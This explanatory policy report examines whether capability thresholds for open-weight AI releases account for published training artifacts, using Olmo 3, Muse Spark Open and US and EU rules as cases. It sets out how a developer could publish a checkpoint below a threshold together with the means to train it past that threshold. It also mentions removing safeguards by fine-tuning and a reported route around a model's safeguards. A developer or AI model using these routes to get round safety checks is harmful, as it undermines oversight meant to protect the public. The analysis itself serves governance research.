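# Capability thresholds and open AI releases that include the means to finish training

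## What is in an open release, and when is a model finished?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model writes in response to an input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards, and that people who have them can remove built-in safeguards with a little more training. Some rules and company policies therefore make release depend on tests that the developer runs beforehand.

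A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a rule restricts a model's release or requires safeguards. The developer tests the model and may release it if the result falls below the threshold. Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools such as a code interpreter, or further training. A low score can result from weak elicitation as easily as from a weak model, so the threshold's usefulness depends on the quality of the testing.

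In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, released a family of language models called Olmo 3. One of them is a base model with 32 billion weights, meaning a model that has completed the long first part of training, mostly on general text, but not the later part that turns it into an assistant. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model scored 43.8 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Olmo 3.1 Think, which Ai2 trained from the same base, scored 96.2. A rule against releasing any model that scored above 80 would allow the base model, even though Ai2 also published the data, automatic scorers and code that lead from the lower score to the higher one.

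The rule is hypothetical, and Ai2 did not evade anything, since it published the stronger model too. The gap between the two scores is also less exact than it looks, because they come from different test suites and the later suite let the model write up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each problem. Still, the case shows the difficulty of relying on a test of one set of weights at one moment when the release may include the means to change them.

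### What each stage of training does

Training begins with weights that hold no information about language. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text, and an optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly to make the true next token more probable. Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training uses the same procedure on much less text, selected more carefully and heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. Ai2 mid-trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens, then trained it on up to 100 billion more from a mix of long documents and mid-training data so that it could handle longer inputs.

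The result is the base model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a model with 30 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.55 trillion of mid-training, describes a base model at this point as having broad knowledge and skill at prediction. It has not yet learned how to behave, how to work through a long task, or how much computation to spend on an answer.

Post-training covers everything that comes later. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on demonstrations instead of general text. Each demonstration pairs a request with a good response, and training adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.25 million demonstrations for their larger reasoning model, many with long chains of reasoning written by other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They then added preference tuning,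 which uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. They needed no human judges for most pairs because a large Qwen model wrote the better response and a very small one wrote the worse.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no examples to copy. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. But in the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, most of the improvement on MATH came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations. The score was 40.0 for the base model, 94.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 95.1 after reinforcement learning. An assessment of what a release makes possible therefore has to consider published demonstrations as well as published scorers.

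Each stage of training changes the same set of numbers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those numbers, and its format is the same whether the developer saved it in the first week of training or the last.

### One coding task, from prompt to update

A reward environment is a set of tasks with an automatic scorer. In a simple task of the sort that Olmo 3's coding environment contains, the prompt asks for a function that finds the longest run of identical letters in a string. The environment also stores test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output.

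The training program sends the prompt to the current model, which writes a group of attempts, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The environment then runs every attempt against the test cases. Ai2 did this on a cloud service, because some of the tests exist to catch slow programs and would have overwhelmed its own machines. Ettinger and colleagues tried two scoring rules. One scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed, and the other gave 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

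Suppose that two of the eight attempts pass everything under the all-or-nothing rule. The average reward in the group is 0.25. The training program computes an "advantage" for each attempt i, which is its reward minus the group's average:

A(i) = r(i) − mean(r)

The two successes get +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25 each. The optimizer changes the weights to make each token of a successful attempt slightly more probable at its position and each token of a failed attempt slightly less probable. The size of each update is limited. The program then repeats the process on other prompts with the updated model.

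If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Ai2's software discards such groups and draws new prompts to fill the batch. So under all-or-nothing scoring, an environment can only improve the model at tasks it already sometimes completes.

Preparing the tasks also takes work. For several of its coding datasets, Ai2 used a pipeline that rewrote each problem, then generated a solution and test cases. It kept a problem only if the solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests, and it removed any tests the solution failed. The finished set for the reasoning models has about 105,000 prompts. About 23,000 of these are coding tasks, all from datasets that other groups, including NVIDIA, had assembled.

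Environments for agents (models that use software tools over many steps) follow the same pattern with longer attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's framework for building these environments. NeMo Gym runs the model's tool calls and checks the outcome against a known correct result. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model in 21 environment configurations and generated 1.2 million attempts.

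A training pipeline is the code, settings and data that turn a checkpoint into a finished model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one in which a program called NeMo RL controls the training loop. Some processors run the model to produce attempts, NeMo Gym's servers handle the tasks and scoring, and other processors compute updates and send back new weights without waiting for attempts still in progress. An outsider with the checkpoint and environments but no pipeline would have to build or borrow one. "Training artifacts" are everything a developer publishes alongside the weights that helps others train them further: environments, pipelines, datasets, intermediate checkpoints and logs.

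### From weights alone to the whole training run

In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the Olmo models, distinguishes open weights from open source, using the second term only for weights released with training data and code. Real releases fall at various points between the two.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is one of the narrower open releases. In August 2025 the company published the weights of two post-trained models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use, modify and sell them. It also published reference code, which *Motif 3* (2026), another developer's technical report, lists in its bibliography. OpenAI did not release the base models, the training data or the reward environments.

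Alibaba published the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 in two states, the base model and the post-trained one. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the pair to study what post-training changes. Alibaba did not release both for every Qwen3 model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the 32-billion-weight version has no released base model, and that Qwen3's developers did not disclose their pretraining data. Other companies build on such base models. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade starts from Qwen3-8B-Base, according to the list of model ancestries in *Coopshift* (2026).

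NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 release also includes training tools. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper for the model family, states that all of the company's post-training software is open under Apache 2.0. This includes NeMo RL for the training loop and NeMo Gym with a collection of environments. The white paper lists the domains in which NVIDIA trained the models, including mathematics, competitive coding, software engineering, search and general tool use. NVIDIA has also published pretraining and post-training datasets, which Lambert notes are a good part of the data but not all of it. For a later model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA chose the OpenMDW license, which covers weights, data and code together.

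Olmo 3 is close to the far end. Ai2 published the weights of its base models, of its reasoning and chat models and of several experimental ones. It also published its intermediate checkpoints, its evaluation code, its training logs, and the data and code for every stage. For the reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues list the following:

| Stage | Published data | Published code |
|---|---|---|
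| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.9 trillion tokens | OLMo-core |
| Mid-training | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens | OLMo-core |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix, 50 or 100 billion tokens | OLMo-core |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Think SFT, about 2.25 million examples | OLMo-core |
| Preference tuning | Dolci Think DPO, 200,000 prompts with paired responses | Open Instruct |
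| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL, about 105,000 prompts | Open Instruct |

The intermediate checkpoints are frequent enough to follow a model's development almost from the start of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models learn language, uses Olmo 3 checkpoints from step 0 of pretraining to step 1,413,814. Ai2 had already released more than 500 intermediate checkpoints with the first OLMo in early 2024, along with the data, code and training metrics (*OLMo*, 2024). More recently, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December 2026) presents a small research agent together with the framework that generated its training environments, so users can create new environments as well as reuse the old ones.

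### Why "finished" has no technical definition

The mathematics of training doesn't define an end point. Developers stop when they run out of money, when they reach a deadline or when further gains look too small to pursue. Ai2 released its flagship model, Olmo 3 Think, in November after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and published the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think, which made the 750-step model an intermediate checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues write that they stopped at 2,300 steps for lack of computing power and that performance "had not yet fully saturated."

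The label "final" can be imprecise even when a release is unusually well documented. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that the released "final" checkpoint of Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch has no documented training step, except that it came after step 1,900. A finished model can also be built on an unfinished training stage. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team took a checkpoint from partway through its last pass of supervised fine-tuning, trained it with reinforcement learning in four environments for 763 GPU-hours, and released the result.

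Developers do not agree on which training stages a model must complete, which makes it hard for a regulator to define "finished" by a list of stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in many environments, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Apertus 1.5, an open model, went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning. Ai2 trained RL-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning, and Microsoft AI started reinforcement learning on a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. The boundary between a base model and post-training is also unclear. Ai2 deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare for post-training, so the "base" already contains some of what the later stages are meant to teach.

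Training can continue after the developer's last stage, because anyone with the weights can add another. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five separate reinforcement learning runs, in areas such as software engineering and tool use, on a model that NVIDIA had already released. Each run trained a small set of additional weights on top of the published ones.

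Base models are unfinished in an obvious sense, but publishing them is ordinary research practice. Scientists use them to study memorization or to compare training methods from a common starting point, and companies build on them. Ettinger and colleagues say they designed theirs so that reasoning and tool use could be "easily elicited during post-training." A ban on unfinished models would cover this work, while a rule that applied only to finished models would let the developer decide when it applied. "Partly trained weights" is a workable description of a checkpoint published before the developer's usual later stages are complete, but it depends on the developer's habits, and an inspector could not tell from the file whether it applied.

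Olmicro is a harmless example of how wide the gap can be between what a model can do as released and what it can do after further training. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released five small base models with their data, training code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* explains that researchers can resume training from these checkpoints. The release includes no post-trained models or post-training code, according to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. However, oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news item, reports that Ai2 used reinforcement learning to raise the largest base model's score on a 500-problem version of MATH from 37.4 to 77.3 percent. The lower score reflects the model's as-released capability, which is what the published weights can do without further training. Its reachable capability is the most that a given actor could get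 from those weights with a given budget and the published artifacts, so it varies with the actor and the budget. Ai2 reached 77.3 percent with its own code and staff, and an outsider who had to find or write the missing code might get less.

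## What do release rules measure today?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union sets a test score above which a developer may not publish a model's weights. Companies set their own capability thresholds. Governments mostly measure the computation used in training, or test a few models by agreement with their developers. The rules also differ in how much later training they take into account, which determines whether a developer could publish weights that fall below a threshold along with the means to train them past it.

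### Company thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides.

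Under OpenAI's framework, testers are supposed to estimate the most a capable attacker could get out of the model. They use versions that almost never refuse, the strongest settings, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). They are also supposed to match the tests to the access outsiders will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss this way before publishing it. But the framework sets no budget for the fine-tuning, so the result depends on how hard the testers try. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

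Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, but its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, treated capability results as going out of date. It required the company to reassess a model after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, even if the model itself had not changed.

Meta came to opposite conclusions about two versions of one model family in 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assessed the first Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities as likely "high risk" before safeguards. Meta added several layers of safeguards, found that the model refused hazardous requests at a state-of-the-art rate, and released it as the model behind the Meta AI assistant, but did not release the weights. Consensus Drift's newsletter article *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang,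 as saying that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing." This is probably because some safeguards, such as filters around the model, only work while Meta runs it.

In August, Meta promised to open the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta writes that it gave the model additional safety post-training because the weights would be public, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release."

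Meta does not say in the announcement whether its testers tried to undo the safety training before they measured the model. If they did, the result is evidence about reachable capability. If they tested only the published version, it is evidence about as-released capability, and the extra safety training may have lowered the score without removing the underlying knowledge. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

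The release also came with ways to train the model further. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in TorchTitan, a library for training large models, and Meta invites developers to use it. This is general-purpose training code, and Meta's announcement mentions no reward environments.

### The federal testing programme

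President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model." Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners and work with officials to choose those partners.

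All of this is voluntary, and by its own terms the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its timetable also assumes that trusted partners get access before the public. An open-weight release has no trusted-partner stage unless the developer adds one.

Officials finished the framework for these tests in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers. Its contents are known only through people who described them to reporters.

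By those accounts, the framework leaves out most of the releases that concern this report. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers only closed, proprietary US models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and exempts open-weight models from US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of the American coverage, adds that exempt models might still face review if their capabilities later jump. Such a review could warn defenders, but the weights would already be public.

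An American developer that published partly trained weights with a full set of environments would therefore face no federal test. The exemption depends on how the developer distributes the model, regardless of what the model can do.

The programme is called voluntary, but it still puts pressure on closed developers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, describes officials deciding which companies could use new frontier models early. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, although a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards.

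Two other voluntary arrangements exist alongside it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. In late September six AI companies signed an accord with the president that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord's commitments concern how companies supervise themselves. The White House was considering whether to make them binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

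### The June directive on two Claude models

The government's most forceful action of the year relied on export law rather than a published threshold. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

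According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's account, officials acted because they were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. If so, the government was judging what the model could do with its safeguards defeated, which is closer to reachable capability than to the behavior of the product as sold. The remedy worked only because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off.

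The department lifted the directive's restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

### Reports of a ceiling on open models

In July, press reports and commentary suggested that the government might go further and limit how capable an open model could be. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) wrote on 12 July that many sources were describing White House discussions of a new executive order on open models. He stressed that nothing was official and thought an order would probably affect Chinese models and government use. He predicted that the most likely action was a ban on, or indefinite delay of, any open-weight model meaningfully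 more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2.

The pressure grew later that month, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Officials suggested an emergency declaration restricting transactions in Chinese models and a ban on their use in government, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Much of the dispute concerned whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on an American model's outputs, which the company denied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology did a preliminary analysis of the model.

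The August framework instead exempted American developers' open models, and Meta published Muse Spark Open two months later. The capability ceiling is still a forecast, and Lambert's version would be hard to apply to partly trained weights because it compares an open model with finished models.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a general model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

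A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by calling the last part of its training a separate project. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model. If the company instead publishes the pretrained weights and outsiders do the reinforcement learning, the company's total stays at 9 × 10^25 because the outsiders' computation does not count toward it. The outsiders do not become frontier developers unless they use, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold.

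A harder case is a company that publishes a checkpoint trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and intends to continue training past 10^26. The company already qualifies as a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use that much computation. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies when a developer deploys a frontier model, and on a literal reading the checkpoint is not yet one.

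SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also explain how they decide whether they have modified a model enough to require a new report. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In effect, California can hold OpenAI or Meta to the thresholds each wrote for itself, including whatever it promised about testing fine-tuned versions. If a developer promises only to test the weights as shipped, the law does not require more.

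New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required more. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. However, its cost threshold counted only the computation in a model's final training run.

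Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments modeled on SB 53. The amended act relies on published frameworks instead of the prohibition and the detailed testing provision, and it no longer requires developers to consider modification by others. It accounts better for the developer's own later training because, like California's law, it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward 10^26 operations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

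Computation is also an imperfect stand-in for capability. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model, with about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, this gives roughly 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the California threshold.

Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States, may not be a frontier model under California law. It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion for each token, so pretraining alone would pass the law's threshold of 10^26 operations only after about 400 trillion tokens. For comparison, Microsoft AI reported 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1. Meta's announcement gives no token count, and reinforcement learning may have added many more operations,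 so the total could be above or below the threshold.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by capability and uses training computation as a proxy. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users.

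Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines directly address unfinished models. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and any later development by the provider counts as part of the same model, whether before or after the model goes on the market. A developer that published partly trained weights in Europe and then finished the training itself would still have one model, with one running total of computation. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, which came from the same reinforcement learning run a month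 apart, would count as one model.

A separate test covers "downstream modifiers," outsiders who continue a model's training. The guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if it uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

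A third of the original computation is a lot for post-training. For Olmo 3 it would be about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Indic-language team mentioned earlier trained its model with reinforcement learning for 763 GPU-hours. If each GPU did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that run used about 10^21 FLOP, or roughly one three-hundredth of the Olmo 3 threshold. The models are different and the GPU speed is an assumption, but the gap is too wide for either to change the conclusion. A modifier could make a model much more skilled in one area without ever becoming a provider. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at the time and said it was set with future ones in mind.

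The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closest to addressing what a model could become. It is a voluntary way for providers to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means.

The code's safety chapter calls for signatories to evaluate models with state-of-the-art elicitation, and lists fine-tuning among the methods. Their testers should draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as realistic misuse actors could. When signatories decide that a risk is acceptable, they also have to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. Safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as clever prompts. If further post-training or new tools materially change what the model can do, the signatory has to update its report to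 the Commission.

### Which rules consider more than the shipped weights

| Rule | What it measures | On which object | When | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Capability in three risk areas | The model after elicitation, with fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Before deployment, and during development for Critical models | OpenAI | Company policy |
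| Meta's scaling framework | Severe risks, including chemical and biological | Muse Spark Open; extent of retraining not stated in the announcement | Before release | Meta | Company policy |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Closed US models, according to press reports | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Developers, voluntarily | In force; framework unpublished |
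| Commerce directive | No published measure | Two named hosted models | From 12 June 2026 | Anthropic | Lifted 30 June |
| Ceiling on open models | Capability relative to existing models | Open weights | Before release | Unclear | Only reported and forecast |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the larger duties | The model, including the developer's later training | At or before deployment | Developer | In force |
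| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the larger duties | As in SB 53 | At or before deployment | Developer | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | High-impact capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The model through the provider's whole lifecycle | From the start of pretraining | Provider, or a modifier above one third | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | The model after elicitation, with a margin for later gains | Throughout the lifecycle | Signatories | In force, voluntary |

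On the public evidence, the federal benchmark and the reported ceiling apply only to the weights as shipped. The executive order does not require testers to train a model further, although the classified process might include this. Meta's framework could apply only to the shipped weights or also account for further training, depending on how the company tested Muse Spark Open.

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the EU guidelines also count the developer's own later training. This blocks the simplest way to avoid a threshold, which is to publish an early checkpoint and then finish training it under another name. It does little about a company that leaves the rest of the training to others, because their computation counts separately and usually falls far below any threshold.

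Only OpenAI's framework and the EU code call for tests of what outsiders could do with the weights. Neither lists published environments, datasets or training code for testers to try. But both tie the tests to what a realistic attacker could do, and an attacker would have whatever the developer published with the weights. A tester who fine-tuned the model with weaker materials than those in the release would underestimate that attacker.

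## How could a release stay under a threshold and still put the capability in reach?

Two quantities define the gap between as-released and reachable capability. C(M) is the as-released capability of a set of weights M, expressed as a test score. R(M, A, b) is the reachable capability for an actor with budget b and published artifacts A. If A is "none," the developer has published only the weights, and the actor can supplement them only with what other people have already made public.

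A rule with threshold T restricts release when C(M) ≥ T. It misses every case in which

C(M) < T ≤ R(M, A, b)

R can't be lower than C, because an actor can always use the weights untouched. Artifacts can't lower R either, because an actor can ignore them. The gap between the two scores therefore divides into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

Due to the weights: R(M, none, b) − C(M)

Due to the artifacts: R(M, A, b) − R(M, none, b)

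If most of the gap is due to the weights, withholding environments and code does little to close it, and a regulator who wants to close it has to restrict the weights. If most of the gap is due to the other artifacts, the developer could publish only the weights.

### Three actors and one checkpoint

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a rule forbids publishing any model that scores 60 or more out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and a developer publishes a checkpoint that scores 35. With the developer's environments, demonstrations and training code, an outsider would need $200,000 to raise the checkpoint's score to 60. Without them, it would cost $2 million, because the outsider would have to write tasks and scorers, collect demonstrations and pay for training runs that fail. Three actors download the release.

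| Actor | Budget | Score as released | Best score with weights only | Best score with weights and artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20,000 | 35 | 38 | 42 |
| Medium | $500,000 | 35 | 48 | 70 |
| Large | $20 million | 35 | 80 | 80 |

The rule allows the release because 35 is below 60. The artifacts move only the medium actor past 60, from 48 to 70. The small actor stays below 60 even with them, and the large actor can reach it without them. The medium actor gains 35 points in total, 13 from the weights and 22 from the artifacts.

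More generally, let K(A) be the cost of reaching the threshold with the artifacts and K(none) the cost without them. The artifacts change the outcome for actors whose budgets satisfy

K(A) ≤ b < K(none)

In the example, this band runs from $200,000 to $2 million. How much harm the artifacts could do depends on who falls within it. A large state's intelligence agency is probably above the band and a hobbyist below it, but a start-up or a well-funded criminal group could be inside.

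The table leaves out what each actor could do without this release. The large actor might reach 80 by starting from another company's base model, and an actor with enough money could train a model from scratch. A rule that restricted any model someone could use to reach the threshold with unlimited money would therefore restrict every model. A rule based on reachable capability has to specify a budget.

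*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes developers moving toward this kind of test. Developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" rather than looking for the absolute limit of a model's capabilities. The time limit matters as well as the budget because training methods improve, and a task that costs $2 million this year may cost much less next year.

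### What evasion needs

The developer in the example could get around the rule only because several conditions held at once. One was that much of the capability arrived late in training, so the checkpoint was well below the threshold and the finished model was above it. Olmo 3's scores on MATH rose this way, but other skills may not. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models that had used the same amount of pretraining computation. The base models were already close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It is therefore easier to stay under a threshold when the skill it covers is mostly reasoning rather than recall.

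Finishing the training also has to be cheap. If it cost $5 million even with the artifacts, the medium actor couldn't afford it. Industry trends may make this harder for an evader, since Goemans and colleagues describe post-training as increasingly resource-intensive since late 2024. But an outsider who wants only one skill doesn't have to repeat all of a developer's post-training.

The artifacts matter only if they are scarce. If someone else already gives away equally good environments and code, K(none) falls toward K(A) and the band closes. Publishing another set then changes little, though the weights may still be a problem.

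This gap exists only if the rule tests the checkpoint as released. A tester who spent $500,000 training it further with the developer's own materials would get a score of 70 and block the release. Some developers already run similar tests. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that the maliciously fine-tuned models scored below o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level, and that this finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes a similar study in which the company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. Because that training was meant to remove refusals, it would not necessarily show how far reinforcement learning on the dangerous skill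 itself could raise the score, which is what matters for partly trained weights.

Evading a threshold only makes a difference if no comparable finished model is already free to download. Part of Thinking Machines' case for releasing Inkling was that other open models were as strong or stronger in the dangerous areas.

### The same release for different reasons

A developer deliberately evades a threshold if it releases an earlier checkpoint because it knows or expects that the finished model would exceed it, and also publishes the remaining materials so that users can complete the training. An ordinary scientific release, such as Ai2's Olmicro checkpoints, can look the same. The largest Olmicro model has only 2.7 billion weights, so nobody is likely to mistake its release for an attempt to evade a safety rule, but if the model were a hundred times larger, an outsider couldn't tell the difference.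 The evidence of intent would be inside the company, for instance a test showing that the finished model exceeded the threshold, followed by a decision to publish an earlier version.

A rule against deliberate evasion would not restrict the ordinary scientific release, although the medium actor in the example gets 70 with either release. A rule based on what a release makes possible would treat both releases the same way and would restrict some honest research.

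A developer could also publish the weights in March and the environments in September. Testers would then have no environments to use in March, and a rule about model releases might not apply in September because the developer wouldn't be releasing a model. Regulators could require the developer to test the March weights with the September environments before publishing the environments. By then the developer couldn't recall the weights, but it could still withhold the environments.

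The materials can also come from someone else. Meta published Llama-3-405B in July 2024, and another group published s1, a set of 1,000 written-out reasoning traces, in February 2025. Fine-tuning on those traces could cheaply turn Llama-3-405B into a model that reasons at length before it answers, according to a comment under *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Neither group had to intend this result, and Meta could not have used s1 to test for it before release because the dataset did not exist yet.

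### Measuring compute and prediction loss instead

The comment about Llama was a reply to someone who wanted to set a capability threshold for open models at "full ARA" (autonomous replication and adaptation), where a model can copy itself, obtain resources and adapt without human help. The commenter objected that a model could be below that threshold at release and cross it later, once people had learned how to draw out abilities already latent in the weights. The commenter argued that regulators should measure the spread of open models by training computation and perplexity.

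Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If L is the average prediction loss per token, using natural logarithms, perplexity is

exp(L)

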